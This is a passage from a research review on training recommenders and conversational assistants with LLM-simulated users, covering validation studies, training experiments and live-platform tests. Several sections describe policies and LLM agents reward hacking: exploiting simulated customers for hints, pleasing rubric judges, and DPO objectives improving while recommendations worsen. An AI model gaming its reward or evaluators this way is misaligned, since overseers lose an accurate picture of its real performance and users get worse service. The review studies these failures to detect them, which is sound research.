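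Human judges also cannot see what a user feels. In Meshi and colleagues' study, shoppers rated their own satisfaction after each task, and other people rated it after reading the conversations. The readers' ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.16 with the shoppers' own. The readers agreed much more closely with a language model's ratings (0.58), so two outside judges can agree and both be wrong about the user.

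For training, a simulated user must react correctly when the recommendations change. Meshi and colleagues built a test for this, called *counterfactual validation*. They had 897 people shop for clothes with a chatbot, and sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad version that misread requests and searched poorly. With the bad version, people's reported frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16 and their satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. They then built simulators using only conversations with the good chatbot and connected them to the bad one.

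Simulators that learned from real conversations, either by fine-tuning or through examples in the prompt, became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. A simulator given only written instructions adapted less realistically, even though its prompt included an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed. The full detector still identified nearly all conversations from the three simulators as artificial. A simulator can therefore react in the right direction even when it is easy to recognise, and reacting in the right direction is more useful for training than fluent imitation.

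The test covers one large, obvious change, and a language model judged the simulated frustration. Training makes many small changes to a policy and keeps those the simulator rates highly, so a simulator could react properly to a terrible chatbot and still overrate a slightly flattering one. Meshi and colleagues leave open how accurate a simulator must be for training.

A simulator trained on real data can also absorb the behaviour of the recommender that was in use when the data was collected. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) examines simulators that learn from conversations labelled by how they ended, for example with a purchase. The label depends partly on what the old recommender did. Suppose users buy whenever they see a suitable item, and not otherwise. If the old recommender showed one in half the conversations, half would be labelled "buyer". A simulator that made half its users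 buyers would match the logs, but it would predict the same 50 per cent purchase rate whether a new recommender always showed suitable items or never did.

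## Training experiments that tested whether simulated gains carry over

Comparing simulated users with real ones reveals a simulator's errors, but not what a policy will learn from them. To find that out, researchers have to train a policy on one simulator and test it on something else, such as another simulator, a benchmark built from real conversations, or people. Two studies from 2026 did this, but both trained conversational assistants, not recommenders, and only one tested the result on people.

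### One assistant, four simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, as assistants. They used the same algorithm and judges for each copy and varied only the simulated user.

Each simulated conversation has an intent, a short summary of what a real person once wanted from a chatbot. The intents come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. The simulator is given the intent, but the assistant has to infer it from the user's messages. A conversation lasts at most five exchanges. Two other language models then read the intent and the whole conversation and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of their scores. A training run used GRPO with five conversations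 in each group, and about 100,000 simulated conversations in total.

All four simulators were built on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- The *basic role-player* follows a prompt that tells it to act as a human user, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. Most earlier work on training assistants used simulators of this type.
- The *real-opening role-player* has the same prompt, but its first message comes from a real conversation.
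- The *persona role-player* also starts with a real message, and its prompt may add a trait such as impatience or careless typing.
- The *fine-tuned simulator* learned from the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It starts with a real message too.

The personas could have disrupted training, because an assistant will score lower with an impatient user than with an easy-going one, even if its answers are just as good. Suh and colleagues therefore used the same persona for all five conversations in a GRPO group.

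### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

After training, the researchers paired each assistant with every simulator, including one that no assistant had trained with. They had fine-tuned this held-out simulator on later WildChat conversations, most of them with newer GPT models. The table shows the average reward, rescaled to 0–100.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained on basic role-player | Trained on real-opening role-player | Trained on persona role-player | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
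|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real-opening role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the basic role-player and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator score almost the same when tested with the basic role-player (88.5 and 88.7). When tested with the held-out simulator, they score 73.0 and 82.8.

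The held-out simulator somewhat favours the second assistant, because both fine-tuned simulators were trained on data from visitors to the same website. But that assistant also scored highest with all three role-players, none of which was used to train it.

When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between the assistant trained on it and the one trained on the real-opening role-player widened over the course of a conversation. Later messages became harder to answer and every assistant's score fell, but the score of the assistant trained on the role-player fell faster. When the real-opening role-player played the user, the gap stayed about the same, because the role-player's follow-up messages were orderly and cooperative however long the conversation lasted.

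### What people preferred

To test the assistants with people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from two anonymous assistants. Both assistants answered every message, and their answers appeared side by side in random positions. The participant chose the better answer and explained why, and the conversation continued from that answer. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair.

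People preferred the assistant trained on the basic role-player to the untrained one in 50.6 per cent of choices, counting ties as half. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 46.5 to 54.9 per cent, so the training may have helped slightly, hurt slightly or made no difference. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of choices against the untrained one (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent against the one trained on the basic role-player (53.4 to 61.1).

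In their comments, participants liked the thoroughness and tidy structure of the assistant trained on the basic role-player, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points. They described the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator as more natural and more attentive to context, though some thought its answers were too long or too literary.

The researchers also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations from the same source as WildChat. The assistant is given each conversation up to the user's last message, and three models that were not used in training check its reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The next table compares the results for the two assistants that people tried.

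| | Trained on basic role-player | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward with its training partner | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Gain in reward with the held-out simulator | 11.9 | 21.7 |
| Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Wins against the untrained assistant among people | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The held-out simulator ranked the two assistants correctly, but its results also suggested that training on the basic role-player had helped a good deal, when people noticed no improvement. One possible reason is that the reward with the held-out simulator still came from judges scoring by the training rubric. An assistant that had learned to write answers these judges score highly would do well with any simulated user. Changing the simulator but keeping the judges therefore doesn't test whether the assistant has learned to exploit the judges.

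### How much the human study can show

The same judges rated both assistants, so the difference between 58.1 and 50.6 per cent must come from the simulated users, apart from chance variation between training runs. The fine-tuned simulator writes more realistic replies than the basic role-player, but it also starts from a real opening message. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the win rate of the assistant trained with the role-player against the untrained assistant from 55.4 to 59.9 per cent, and personas raised it to 61.3. People did not try the assistants trained with these better role-players, so some of the advantage they saw for the fine-tuned simulator may be due to the openings.

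It is also unclear whether the assistant exploited the basic role-player or had too little practice with difficult users. Suh and colleagues describe the failure mainly as a mismatch between training and use. Role-players are predictable, so the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations, while real people rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get frustrated. An assistant can be unprepared for this without having learned to exploit the simulator. Either explanation is consistent with the simulated reward rising by 20 points without a detectable benefit to people.

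Suh and colleagues chose one version of each assistant, at the point where its reward stopped rising, and tested only that version with people. An earlier version might have been better or worse, so the study doesn't show overoptimisation in the sense of performance that rises and then falls.

The participants also didn't see how each assistant would behave over a whole conversation. Both assistants responded to the same history, made up of the answers the participant had preferred so far. An assistant that gradually leads a conversation off course would look better in this design than it would alone, because the other assistant's good answers would keep bringing the conversation back on course.

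The tasks were all writing tasks in English, and the assistants were small. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of the user. Recommendation is closer to writing because the right choice depends on the person, but this is only an analogy. The simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench with an even smaller assistant of 1.5 billion parameters.

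### Larger simulators, or none at all

To test whether a more capable model makes a better simulated user, Suh and colleagues built the persona role-player on two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Assistants trained with these role-players beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 60.0 and 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for the assistant trained with the original role-player, and none of these differences was significant. The researchers attribute this to stronger models writing more fluently but not more like people. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

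Making the fine-tuned simulator larger did improve the assistants trained with it. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so nearly all of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages more accurately, which suggests that they learned more from the same conversations.

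Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with no simulated user. It read real WildChat conversations up to one of the user's messages and wrote a single reply, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, this assistant won at least 57.3 per cent of comparisons against each assistant trained on a role-player, and did about as well as the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator (49.3 per cent). WildBench suits this kind of training because the benchmark also asks for one reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with the held-out simulator, the assistant scored 80.9, compared with 82.8 for the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator and 76.8 for the one trained on the persona role-player.

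In these tests, training with a role-playing simulator mostly worked worse than training without one. Recommender developers can't copy the simulator-free method exactly, because it relies on judges who can score any reply, while logged data covers only the lists that people saw.

The study also suggests which kinds of realism matter. The researchers compared each simulator's messages with real ones on nine measures and checked whether the more realistic simulators had produced better assistants. Measures such as message length, closeness in meaning and when the conversation ended broadly followed the assistants' WildBench results, while others, such as word length and capitalisation, did not. The simulators differed most in ending the conversation. Role-players almost never ended it, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real user had. Simulated users with the same fault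 in a recommender would never leave.

### A customer who always answers the same way

In the second study, performance rises and then falls during training. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial customer-service tasks and trains agents on them. In one example, an agent books business trips for a company's employees, and flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval. The database has these rules built in and rejects any change that would break them. A simulated customer explains what they want, and the agent looks up information and changes the records.

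The reward depends on the database. Let D be the number of rows that appear in the current database or in the correct final one, but not in both, and let D₀ be its value at the start. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the agent's progress is

P = 1 − min(D, D₀) / D₀

and the reward for each action is the change in P. An action that breaks a rule earns a fixed penalty instead. Suppose a customer wants to cancel two bookings. Each booking contributes two rows to D, the current version and the cancelled version, so D₀ is 4. Cancelling the first booking lowers D to 2 and earns 0.5. Cancelling somebody else's booking by mistake then raises D back to 4 and loses the 0.5. The simulated customer's opinion of the agent does not count.

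Zeng and colleagues nevertheless suspected that an agent could exploit the simulated customer. The agent might learn, for example, which wording of a question gets extra hints from the simulator. The database would then record a genuine success, but the same question might get nothing useful from a real customer.

To test this, they trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and varied only the customer's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a language model varies its wording. One agent trained with a customer at temperature 0.1, who would answer the same question in nearly the same way every time, and the other with a customer at temperature 1. If a model gives the next word a probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability is proportional to p^(1/T). A word that is twice as likely as its only alternative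 is chosen two times in three at temperature 1, but 99.9 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1, because the ratio becomes 2¹⁰ to 1.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench tasks described earlier, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| Training customer | Reward in training | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
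|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | Higher, and rises faster | Stays high | In retail tasks, peaks around steps 600 to 700, then falls sharply |
| Temperature 1 | Lower | Stable | Stable or improving, and eventually the better of the two |

The first agent's results look like overoptimisation when GPT-4.1 plays the customer in place of the training simulator. The agent got better at the tasks for several hundred steps and then got worse. Neither its training reward nor tests on new tasks with the training simulator showed the decline.

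No people took part in this experiment. GPT-4.1 is another role-playing simulator and probably shares some of DeepSeek's tendencies, such as being polite and giving details early. An agent that exploited a shared tendency would do well with both models and badly with people. The agent trained at temperature 1 is more robust to a change of language model, but that doesn't guarantee it would serve real customers well. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained on the basic role-player improved with every other simulator, and people still did not prefer it.

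Zeng and colleagues infer the exploitation from these curves. A similar pattern could also appear if the first agent slowly forgot how to handle wordings that its simulated customer never used. Both explanations support testing with a different simulator throughout training, not only at the end.

LOGIGEN's main result is open to the same doubt, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The best agent completed 79.5 per cent of the τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7 per cent before training. The training customer was at temperature 1, which the experiment suggests is the safer setting, but reporting the test with GPT-4.1 for the best agent too would have been more convincing.

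### When the simulated user also supplies the reward

The reward came from judges in one study and from a database check in the other. The simulated users supplied only the transition to the next state, so the gains failed to carry over because of how those users behaved.

Many recommenders trained on simulated users also get their reward from the simulator, as in SUBER. No experiment has directly compared this with getting the reward from another source, so the rest of this argument is inference.

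A reward that doesn't come from the simulated user limits what a policy can gain by exploiting that user. LOGIGEN's agent may trick its simulated customer into giving hints, but it still has to make the right changes to the database. If the simulated user supplies the reward, a policy can earn a high reward immediately by recommending a film that the simulator overrates, even if the recommendation achieves nothing else.

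Errors in the reward and the transition can also multiply. Suppose a real user clicks on two clips per screen and stays for ten screens, for a total of 20 clicks. A simulator that predicts three clicks per screen but the right number of screens overestimates the total by 10, as does one that predicts 15 screens but the right number of clicks per screen. A simulator with both errors predicts 45 clicks, an overestimate of 25, which is more than the two separate errors combined. A policy trained to maximize return will tend to choose feeds where both errors are large.

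Such errors may well occur together in language models. Kim and colleagues found that making a simulated user more active also made that user more satisfied with the same films. Excessive agreeableness could likewise raise a simulated user's ratings and keep the user browsing.

An ordinary recommender, however, has fewer ways to influence a simulated user than a chatbot has. It can only choose items from a catalogue, so it can't discover wording that makes the simulator give hints. This protection is weaker for recommenders that hold conversations or write their own descriptions. Suh and colleagues' experiment also had reward errors, since its judges were language models with their own biases. LOGIGEN provides clearer evidence that exploitation can arise through the transition alone.

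### Reward hacking in recommenders without a simulator

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies a related problem in language models that learn to recommend from preference data. It reports that such a model can keep improving on its training objective while its recommendations stop improving or get worse.

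Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, describe the training method in which this can happen. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) shows the model a user's history, an item that the user went on to choose and another item, often picked at random. For each item e, it computes an implicit reward

r(e) = β log(π(e) / π₀(e))

where π(e) is the probability that the model now recommends the item, π₀(e) is the probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant. It then minimises

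−log σ(r(chosen) − r(other)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This objective depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Suppose β is 1 and training lowers the probability of the chosen item from 10 to 5 per cent and that of the other item from 1 to 0.01 per cent. The implicit rewards are then −0.69 and −4.61, a difference of 3.91, and the objective improves from 0.69 to 0.02. But the model is now half as likely to recommend what the user wanted. The lost probability has gone to items outside the comparison, which do not affect the objective.

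SIRIUS, the remedy in the conference paper, is meant to correct this focus on a small set of comparisons. It adds training signals that help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones more generally. It improved recommendations on several benchmarks and made models less prone to optimise the wrong objective.

Tan and colleagues' recommender instead proposes 16 items for a user and learns from logged choices, with rewards and penalties much like VerRec's. It ranked items better than earlier methods on two sets of Amazon reviews and one from Yelp, with relative gains of 27, 12 and 9 per cent.

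None of this is simulator exploitation, because the preferences come from real people's logged choices, not from simulated users. The fault lies in how the objective uses those preferences. In both cases, though, the training score keeps rising after the recommendations have stopped improving. Researchers could detect the problem here because they had real choices to test against.

Tan and colleagues also consider using a conventional recommender's score for each proposed item as the reward, which is closer to using a simulated user. If that recommender overrates some items, a policy trained on its scores could learn to propose them, as it could with a simulated viewer.

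### The experiment that is still missing

Lin and colleagues warn that recommenders trained on a simulator may overfit to its quirks, do well in offline tests and then fail with real users, a risk they call "simulator-policy mismatch". They are particularly concerned about recommenders built from language-model agents, which may exploit loopholes in how the simulator generates its feedback. They also warn that small errors in simulated reactions can build up as the recommender and the users keep responding to each other, until the results are a poor guide to users' long-term welfare.

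These warnings come from a survey and are not backed by experiments of its own. Suh and colleagues' results make the first warning more plausible, but those results come from writing assistants. Lin and colleagues recommend evaluating simulators as models in their own right, partly by statistically comparing their behaviour with that of real users. Only some of the nine measures in Suh and colleagues' study were related to how well the trained assistant did, which suggests that the statistics for this comparison should be chosen with care.

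A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained a recommender on an LLM user simulator and then tested it on real people. One may exist elsewhere, but there is little direct evidence for or against the main claim about these simulators, which is that people benefit from recommenders trained on them.

Suh and colleagues' design could be adapted to fill this gap. Researchers would start with one recommender, train copies of it on several simulators with the same algorithm, and let people use the trained copies. Keeping versions from different stages of training would help, because people's satisfaction might peak long before the simulated reward does. Each person should use one recommender for a whole session, so the experiment can reveal errors in how the simulators model users tiring and leaving.

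Some researchers have compared simulators with past experiments on live platforms. *AlignUSER* (2026), for example, uses records of 55 A/B tests on a food recommendation platform to check whether the strategies that led real users to visit more pages have the same effect on simulated users. Like the A/B Agent comparison, this tests a simulator only on recommenders that were not trained on it. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* distinguishes this use of simulators from training, and notes that further work on simulators is especially important when they are used to optimise policies that influence users over time.

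## Evidence from live platforms

Platforms can check a simulator against real users in two ways. They can use it to predict the result of an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system, or they can train a policy in the simulator, deploy it and see how people respond. A simulator can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it correctly predicts that users prefer cookery clips to news but greatly overestimates how much they like pranks. It will correctly predict the result of an A/B test of cookery against news, but a policy trained in it will learn to show pranks.

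Most of the evidence from live platforms on language-model simulators is about prediction. The clearest evidence about training recommenders comes from older simulators that researchers fitted to logs.

### Eight simulators and one A/B test

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from the records of a large Asian shopping platform. It covers 64,729 browsing sessions by 11,010 people and 566,102 products. For each of about 578,000 actions, the data includes the page the shopper saw, the shopper's profile and what they did next. There are 13 possible actions, from scrolling to buying. The researchers also rebuilt the pages, so a simulated shopper can open any product on display, including those the real shopper ignored.

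The benchmark tests simulators at five levels:

- *Valid output*: whether the simulator produces actions that the page allows.
- *Single decisions*: whether it does what the real shopper did next, given the same page.
- *Whole sessions*: whether sessions have the right length, and whether simulated shoppers do the right things after opening a product page.
- *Groups of users*: whether frequent buyers, for example, behave like real frequent buyers.
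- *Totals*: whether click rates, add-to-cart rates and the ways sessions end match the real ones.

The team's own simulator, OPTD, is a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. During training, a fixed copy of the model is the teacher. It receives a summary of what the shopper wanted, drawn from the complete session. OPTD writes its own response to a page without the summary and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word. A limit on how far the summary can change those probabilities keeps OPTD from imitating choices that only make sense with hindsight.

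OPTD matched about 32 per cent of real shoppers' next actions, averaged across action types other than scrolling. No other simulator did better on single sessions. Yet its overall click rate was almost exactly right, because many of its mistakes about individuals cancelled out.

To test predictions, the researchers took two ranking policies that the platform had already compared in an A/B test. They assigned 5,000 simulated users to each policy and calculated

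effect = click rate under the new policy − click rate under the old policy

effect ratio = simulated effect / live effect

A ratio of 1 would be a perfect prediction. The table also gives each fine-tuned simulator's error in the overall click rate (clicks per action in the feed), measured separately on single sessions.

| Simulator | Effect ratio | Error in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, not fine-tuned | 0.004 | – |
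| AlignUSER | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 | 0.028 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 | 0.023 |
| STA | 0.297 | 0.108 |
| OPTD | 0.713 | 0.003 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 1.576 | – |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2.154 | – |

All eight simulators predicted the right direction, although a ratio of 0.004 means almost no response. The fine-tuned simulators responded too weakly to the new policy, and the two general-purpose GPT-6 models responded too strongly.

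A simulator can match the real click rate and still predict the effect of a change badly. Shop-R1's click rate was nearly four times as accurate as STA's, but STA predicted the live effect better. In the extreme case, a simulated shopper who clicked on one product in ten at random could match the real click rate but would never respond to a better ranking.

The comparison involves only one pair of policies, and Zhao, Tang and colleagues report neither the size of the live effect nor confidence intervals for the ratios. Suppose each simulated user saw 30 products and clicked on 5 per cent of them. Chance alone would typically shift the simulated effect by about 0.08 percentage points. That shift would change a ratio by only 0.16 if the live effect was 0.5 points, but if the live effect was 0.05 points, the ratio could easily be off by 1.6, which is more than the gap between OPTD and GPT-6-Luna.

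### How AlignUSER can rank policies well and still miss the size of an effect

AlignUSER's ratio of 0.020 seems hard to reconcile with its developers' own results. The simulator, from Woven by Toyota, learns to predict which page will follow an action. It also generates three alternatives to a real person's choice, checks where each would have led, and learns to explain why the person's choice suited them better.

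*AlignUSER* reports that, on the 55 past A/B tests from a food platform described earlier, its simulator's page counts had a higher rank correlation with the real counts than those of three previous simulators.

Rank correlation ignores the size of effects. For n results, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a result's rank in the simulation and its rank in reality (assuming no ties). Suppose five changes to a feed altered real page visits by −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4 per cent, and a simulator predicted −0.02, 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 per cent. The order is the same, so every d is 0 and the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the effect ratio is 0.02.

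The original AlignUSER study also used a model with 8 billion parameters, while Zhao, Tang and colleagues retrained the method on one with 2 billion. They list a learning rate 500 times lower than the original. They tested it on a shopping feed where more than half the clicks were on clothing, and they measured clicks instead of pages visited. The retrained version also got the average session length wrong by 6.5 actions, when the median real session had 14. Its low ratio may therefore be due more to this version than to the method.

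The correlation may be partly due to differences between the tests. If people visited more pages in December than in June regardless of strategy, a simulator could reproduce that pattern without correctly predicting which strategy was better. *AlignUSER* does not specify whether the correlation is based on the change within each test or on page counts across all the tests.

A correct ranking is enough to choose between two finished policies, but not to decide whether a gain justifies the extra computing or lost advertising. If a simulator understated all differences by the same factor, that alone would not harm training, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. But the random variation in the simulator's answers may not shrink by the same factor. If a real difference of one rating point becomes 0.02 points in the simulation, noise could easily hide it, and GRPO would then magnify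 the noise.

### Replacing live experiments at YouTube Music

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues at Google, 2024) tested how far simulation could replace live experiments on the screen where new YouTube Music users choose artists they like. A policy decides which artists to show next. Live experiments are especially risky here because people sign up only once, so a bad first experience can't be corrected later.

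Their simulated users are neural networks trained on logs, not language models. New users have no listening history, so the researchers took the artists that existing users had played most in their first weeks and treated them as the tastes those users had from the start. One network learned to generate such tastes for new simulated users. Another learned to predict, for each artist on the screen, whether the user would select it and whether they would then stop. The simulated users signed up through test accounts on the production system, so they were shown what real users would have seen.

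The first check tested the simulator on a new policy that favoured artists with a high predicted chance of selection. The simulator had been trained only on data from users under the old policy. The table shows the percentage changes from the old policy to the new one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76 (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25 (−3.57 to 1.07) |
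| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36 (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17 (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78 (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the results after launch than the live experiment did. Its interval was also narrower, but that interval reflects only chance variation in which simulated users took part. Adding more simulated users narrows the interval but doesn't correct a mistaken model of how people behave, as Hsu and colleagues also point out.

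The team next used the simulator to tune a policy. It scored each artist by

predicted chance of selection + λ × coverage

where coverage rewards exploring parts of the music catalogue that the user has not yet been asked about. The production system used λ = 0.1. The researchers simulated nine other values and then tried three of them in a large live experiment, with these changes in the number of artists selected:

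| λ | Simulated change | Live change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |

The simulator ranked the three values correctly and predicted two of the changes closely. It overestimated the change for λ = 0.2, the value it ranked highest, where the gain among users was about a third of what it predicted. The selection example in the theory section predicts this kind of error, since the winner of a search tends to be an option that the simulator overrates. The confidence intervals for this value extend two to three points on either side, so the gap could also be due to sampling luck, which is itself one way a search ends up with an overrated winner.

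The correct ranking is only modest evidence, because a random guess would order three options correctly one time in six. The simulator got the order wrong for the number of artists shown, predicting the largest increase at λ = 0.001 when the largest live increase was at λ = 0.2.

Hsu and colleagues credit their success to a simulator that had learned from reasonably varied behaviour and to new policies that were not radically different from the old ones.

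### Overestimates, underestimates and training

Hsu and colleagues argue that underestimating a policy can do more harm in the long run than overestimating it. A live experiment reveals the true value of an overestimated policy, and the new data can correct the simulator, but an underestimated policy never reaches real users, so nobody discovers the mistake. Over time, development drifts towards the kinds of policy that the simulator predicts well. They propose running live tests of some policies that look poor, more often when the simulator is uncertain about them.

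The ratios in UserArena show how this could happen. Suppose a company runs a live experiment only if the simulator predicts a gain of at least 1 per cent. With Customer-R1's ratio of 0.191, a policy with a real gain of 4 per cent would appear to gain 0.76 per cent, and the company would drop it. With GPT-6-Luna's ratio of 2.154, a policy with a real gain of 0.5 per cent would appear to gain 1.08 per cent. The company would test it, find a smaller gain than predicted, and lose only the cost of the experiment.

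This argument relies on a live test after each prediction. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of comparisons between live tests, and each step moves the policy towards whatever the simulator scores highly. An overestimate early in training can therefore affect the rest of it. The live experiment at the end may show that the final policy is bad, but it won't recover better policies missed during training. Overestimation is therefore the larger problem in training, though it is the smaller one when developers choose from a short list.

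For the same reason, an effect ratio measured on one pair of policies does not transfer to a policy trained in the simulator. The two ranking policies in UserArena came from the platform, and neither was trained on feedback from the simulators. If a policy were optimised against OPTD, the ratio might stay near 0.7, or it might fall to zero or below as the policy learned to recommend products that OPTD overrates. Finding out would require A/B tests of policies from different stages of training.

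### Policies trained in Virtual Taobao

The best-documented attempt to train a policy in a simulator and then deploy it, *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018), is older than LLM user simulators. It deals with product search at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The policy receives a customer's features and search request and outputs a list of numbers that determines how the site sorts the products. The customer then buys something, turns the page or leaves, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for a purchase.

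The simulator has two parts, each trained to produce records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The first part generates customers with their search requests. Ordinary training of this kind produced mainly the most common types of customer, so the researchers added two terms to the training objective, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the mix of types close to the real one. The second part generates the customers' reactions. It learns to imitate the customers and the site's search engine together, so that the simulated customers can respond sensibly when the engine changes.

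Shi and colleagues first ran a search engine with a random policy on part of the live site and collected about 400 million records. This gave them an unusual advantage, because random data covers far more of the possible choices than ordinary logs do. However, collecting data this way gives some customers poor search results.

Even so, the researchers found that a strong learning algorithm, TRPO, could do well in Virtual Taobao and poorly on the real site. The simulator was more accurate for policies that resembled the one in the logs. They could not measure this resemblance directly, because in practice the old policy is often unavailable. But they noticed that most logged actions were small, in the sense that the numbers in the list were close to zero. They therefore reduced the reward for large actions:

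r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is the size at which the penalty starts, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a purchase gives the full reward of 1 after an action of size 0.01, 0.67 after one of size 0.51, and 0.5 after one of size 1.01.

On the real site, the policy trained with a penalty on unusual actions sold more, in both value and volume, than the one trained without it. This is unusually direct evidence of simulator exploitation, because both policies were trained with the same algorithm and simulator and then tested on real customers. Shi and colleagues compared only finished policies, so the result does not show how the damage grew during training. Later methods such as Sim2Rec train a policy across many simulators instead of using such a penalty.

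The penalised policy also beat two supervised methods trained on the same records. Customers bought something on 10.1 per cent of the pages it produced, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 per cent for the supervised methods, and revenue rose by more than 2 per cent. A policy trained entirely in a simulator can therefore serve real customers better than one that imitates successful choices in the logs. Taobao's regular search engine was not one of the baselines, so it is unclear whether the policy would have beaten it.

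Virtual Taobao also left out most of what makes long sessions difficult. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises it for not representing individual products and for using recommendations that have no effect on the customer's next round. In Shi and colleagues' model, a page can influence whether the customer buys, moves to the next page or leaves, but her features and request stay the same when she moves on, so she can't grow bored or develop a new interest. The live result therefore provides evidence about errors in predicting purchases, but little about the transition errors that build up over a long session.

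A simulator also goes out of date. The researchers trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random choices shrank with time. When they instead built the simulators by simply imitating the logs, the policy did worse than random after a month.

Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) later described a playlist policy for Spotify that was trained in simulation, in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*. As at Taobao, the simulated users came from logs rather than a language model, so they were at least based on the people they stood in for. Taobao's success is weak support for training on a role-playing simulator, which may never have been trained on data from the platform's users.

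### Language models in the loop

Two deployments from 2026 give a language-model simulator some influence over a live recommender, though neither uses its reactions as rewards for reinforcement learning.

The ContextSim simulator, described in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gives each simulated user a daily schedule. A user might open a food app on the way home, hungry and with little money to spend. The developers had ContextSim rank possible settings for a recommender and then deployed its choice. They did the same with settings chosen by SimUSER and by NDCG on logged data. These are the results from real logs:

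| Settings chosen by | Share of items viewed | Items liked | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.521 | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| NDCG | 0.535 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER | 0.561 | 5.80 | 4.09 |
| ContextSim | 0.589 | 6.12 | 4.24 |

This is more direct evidence than a correlation about whether people benefit, because the settings chosen using the simulator were tried on real users. The test involved little optimization against the simulator, though, since the simulator only ranked a set of candidates and no policy learned from its reactions. The paper doesn't state how many users took part, how long the comparison lasted or whether the company assigned users to the settings at random. Without random assignment, a busy holiday week could produce differences like these.

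*SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that Kuaishou runs on its shopping platform. The system adjusts the rules that clean up the main recommender's lists, such as limits on similar products, without changing the recommender itself. A language model called UserSim reviews a list as a user would and flags problems. In one case, it flagged three nearly identical massage tools that the existing rules had missed because the catalogue filed them under different categories.

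UserSim checks recommendations against a user's history and flags cases where the system's rules failed. It does not predict clicks or simulate a browsing session. A second language model identifies why the rules failed, and the system proposes a correction from a fixed set of options. A similarity threshold, for example, can move by at most 0.15 in one update. Each proposal must then fix the flagged cases, cause no damage when replayed on past traffic, pass a human review and succeed in an A/B test.

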